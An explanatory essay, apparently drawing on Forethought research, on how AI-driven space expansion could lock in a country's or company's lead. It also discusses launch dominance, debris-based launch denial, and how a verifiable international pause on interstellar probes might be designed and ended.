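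A lead that would fade on Earth could become permanent in space. Suppose a country briefly produces 90 per cent of world output because it has the best technology, and uses that time to take 90 per cent of the solar system's resources. After other countries catch up in technology, it would still have 90 per cent of the energy and be in a strong position to control what left for other stars. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of output could take nearly everything. If each country took a share in proportion to its economy, expansion would preserve inequality between countries without adding to it.

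One informal estimate suggests that starting early gives a large advantage. If somebody spent $500 million on solar collectors that paid for further mining and collectors, a rival who began four years later would have to invest $40 billion to catch up. A sceptic answered that almost none of the necessary technology exists, and that nobody could develop it in secret.

A single company would find it harder. In Forethought's example, the company first gains a monopoly on the best AI and builds up $1 trillion of factories and robots. These would then have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion of physical capital within nine months. Forethought guesses that doubling would take about a year just after AGI, so it considers this plausible but unlikely.

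The first steps toward expanding into space may look like ordinary business. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* examines plans by several technology companies to run AI in orbit, where solar panels get stronger and steadier sunlight. A treaty that mentioned only settlement would not cover these data centers.

Launch capacity is already concentrated. In a November 2026 podcast episode, Forethought's Tom Davidson and its former researcher Avi Parrack discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. They asked whether the country could use this lead to "pull up the ladder" behind it, and how rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, lasers or strikes on launch sites. Whoever industrialises space first would also get the best orbits and more chances to learn from mistakes, and could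 build with material found in space instead of launching it from Earth. Parrack expects the United States to develop the means to dominate space but refrain from using them.

A leader that had established itself farther out might also try to block rivals by filling low orbits with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) finds it mostly doubtful that this would work. At present, debris would destroy about one in two million rockets passing through. Even after a very bad accidental chain of collisions, about 78 per cent would get through, so a country would need to launch 28 per cent more to make up for the losses. Deliberately released fragments could do more damage, but shielding would help, and nobody could put thousands of tons of them into orbit quickly or secretly.

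### What a workable pause would need

Every state and company that could launch a self-copying probe would have to take part in the pause. If the United States comes to hold nearly all launch capacity, it could start a pause almost alone, but other countries would have reason to see this as a way to protect its lead. Bringing China in early would limit the United States' freedom somewhat, but it would protect both countries against being shut out. MacAskill makes a similar argument about sharing the gains from superintelligence, which is that 80 per cent of a very large gain is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it.

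MacAskill compares slowdown agreements between the United States and China to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country gets 3 points a year if both wait and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 5 points that year, but its rival then races too, and the cheater gets 1 point every year after. Neither country gains by cheating if both value next year's points at least half as much as this year's. But if one year of cheating gives a country a lead that nobody can overcome, its rival never gets to respond. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating before the cheater's lead becomes decisive.

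Fast probes would be hard to hide. A 15-tonne probe at 80 per cent of light speed, like those in the 2013 plan, carries as much energy as humanity now uses in about a year and a half. At 1 per cent of light speed, the same probe needs only what a large power station produces in about two years, but it would take 420 years to reach the nearest star. A legal probe at 80 per cent of light speed could leave four centuries later and still arrive first. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on large power plants, launchers and mines in space, unless the pause was meant to last much longer than four centuries.

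A workable rule for ending the pause could combine a fixed term with tasks that people can check, such as testing a ban on torture, agreeing on the status of copied minds and devising a method for dividing the stars. A fixed date alone would end the pause even if nobody had used the time to think. A pause that lasted until "we know what is right" would never end, because somebody will always disagree. The pause could also end in stages, nearest stars first, as critics of Plan A have suggested for property claims.

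Members would need a voting rule for deciding whether the pause continues. If each of 20 members has an independent 95 per cent chance of voting yes, all 20 will agree only 36 per cent of the time. A pause that needs a unanimous vote to continue will therefore probably collapse at its first renewal. If a launch needs a unanimous vote instead, the pause could last a very long time. A two-thirds majority avoids both problems, but members would still have to decide how to count votes. One vote per country would give Tuvalu as much say as India, while weighting votes by population would give India and China together more than a third of the total, enough for a joint veto.

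Countries are more likely to accept a fair rule before they know who will be ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that people cannot leave such agreements to a later superintelligence, because promises to share power are feasible only if made before the intelligence explosion begins. If one country soon controls almost every rocket, countries may have even less time to bargain as equals.
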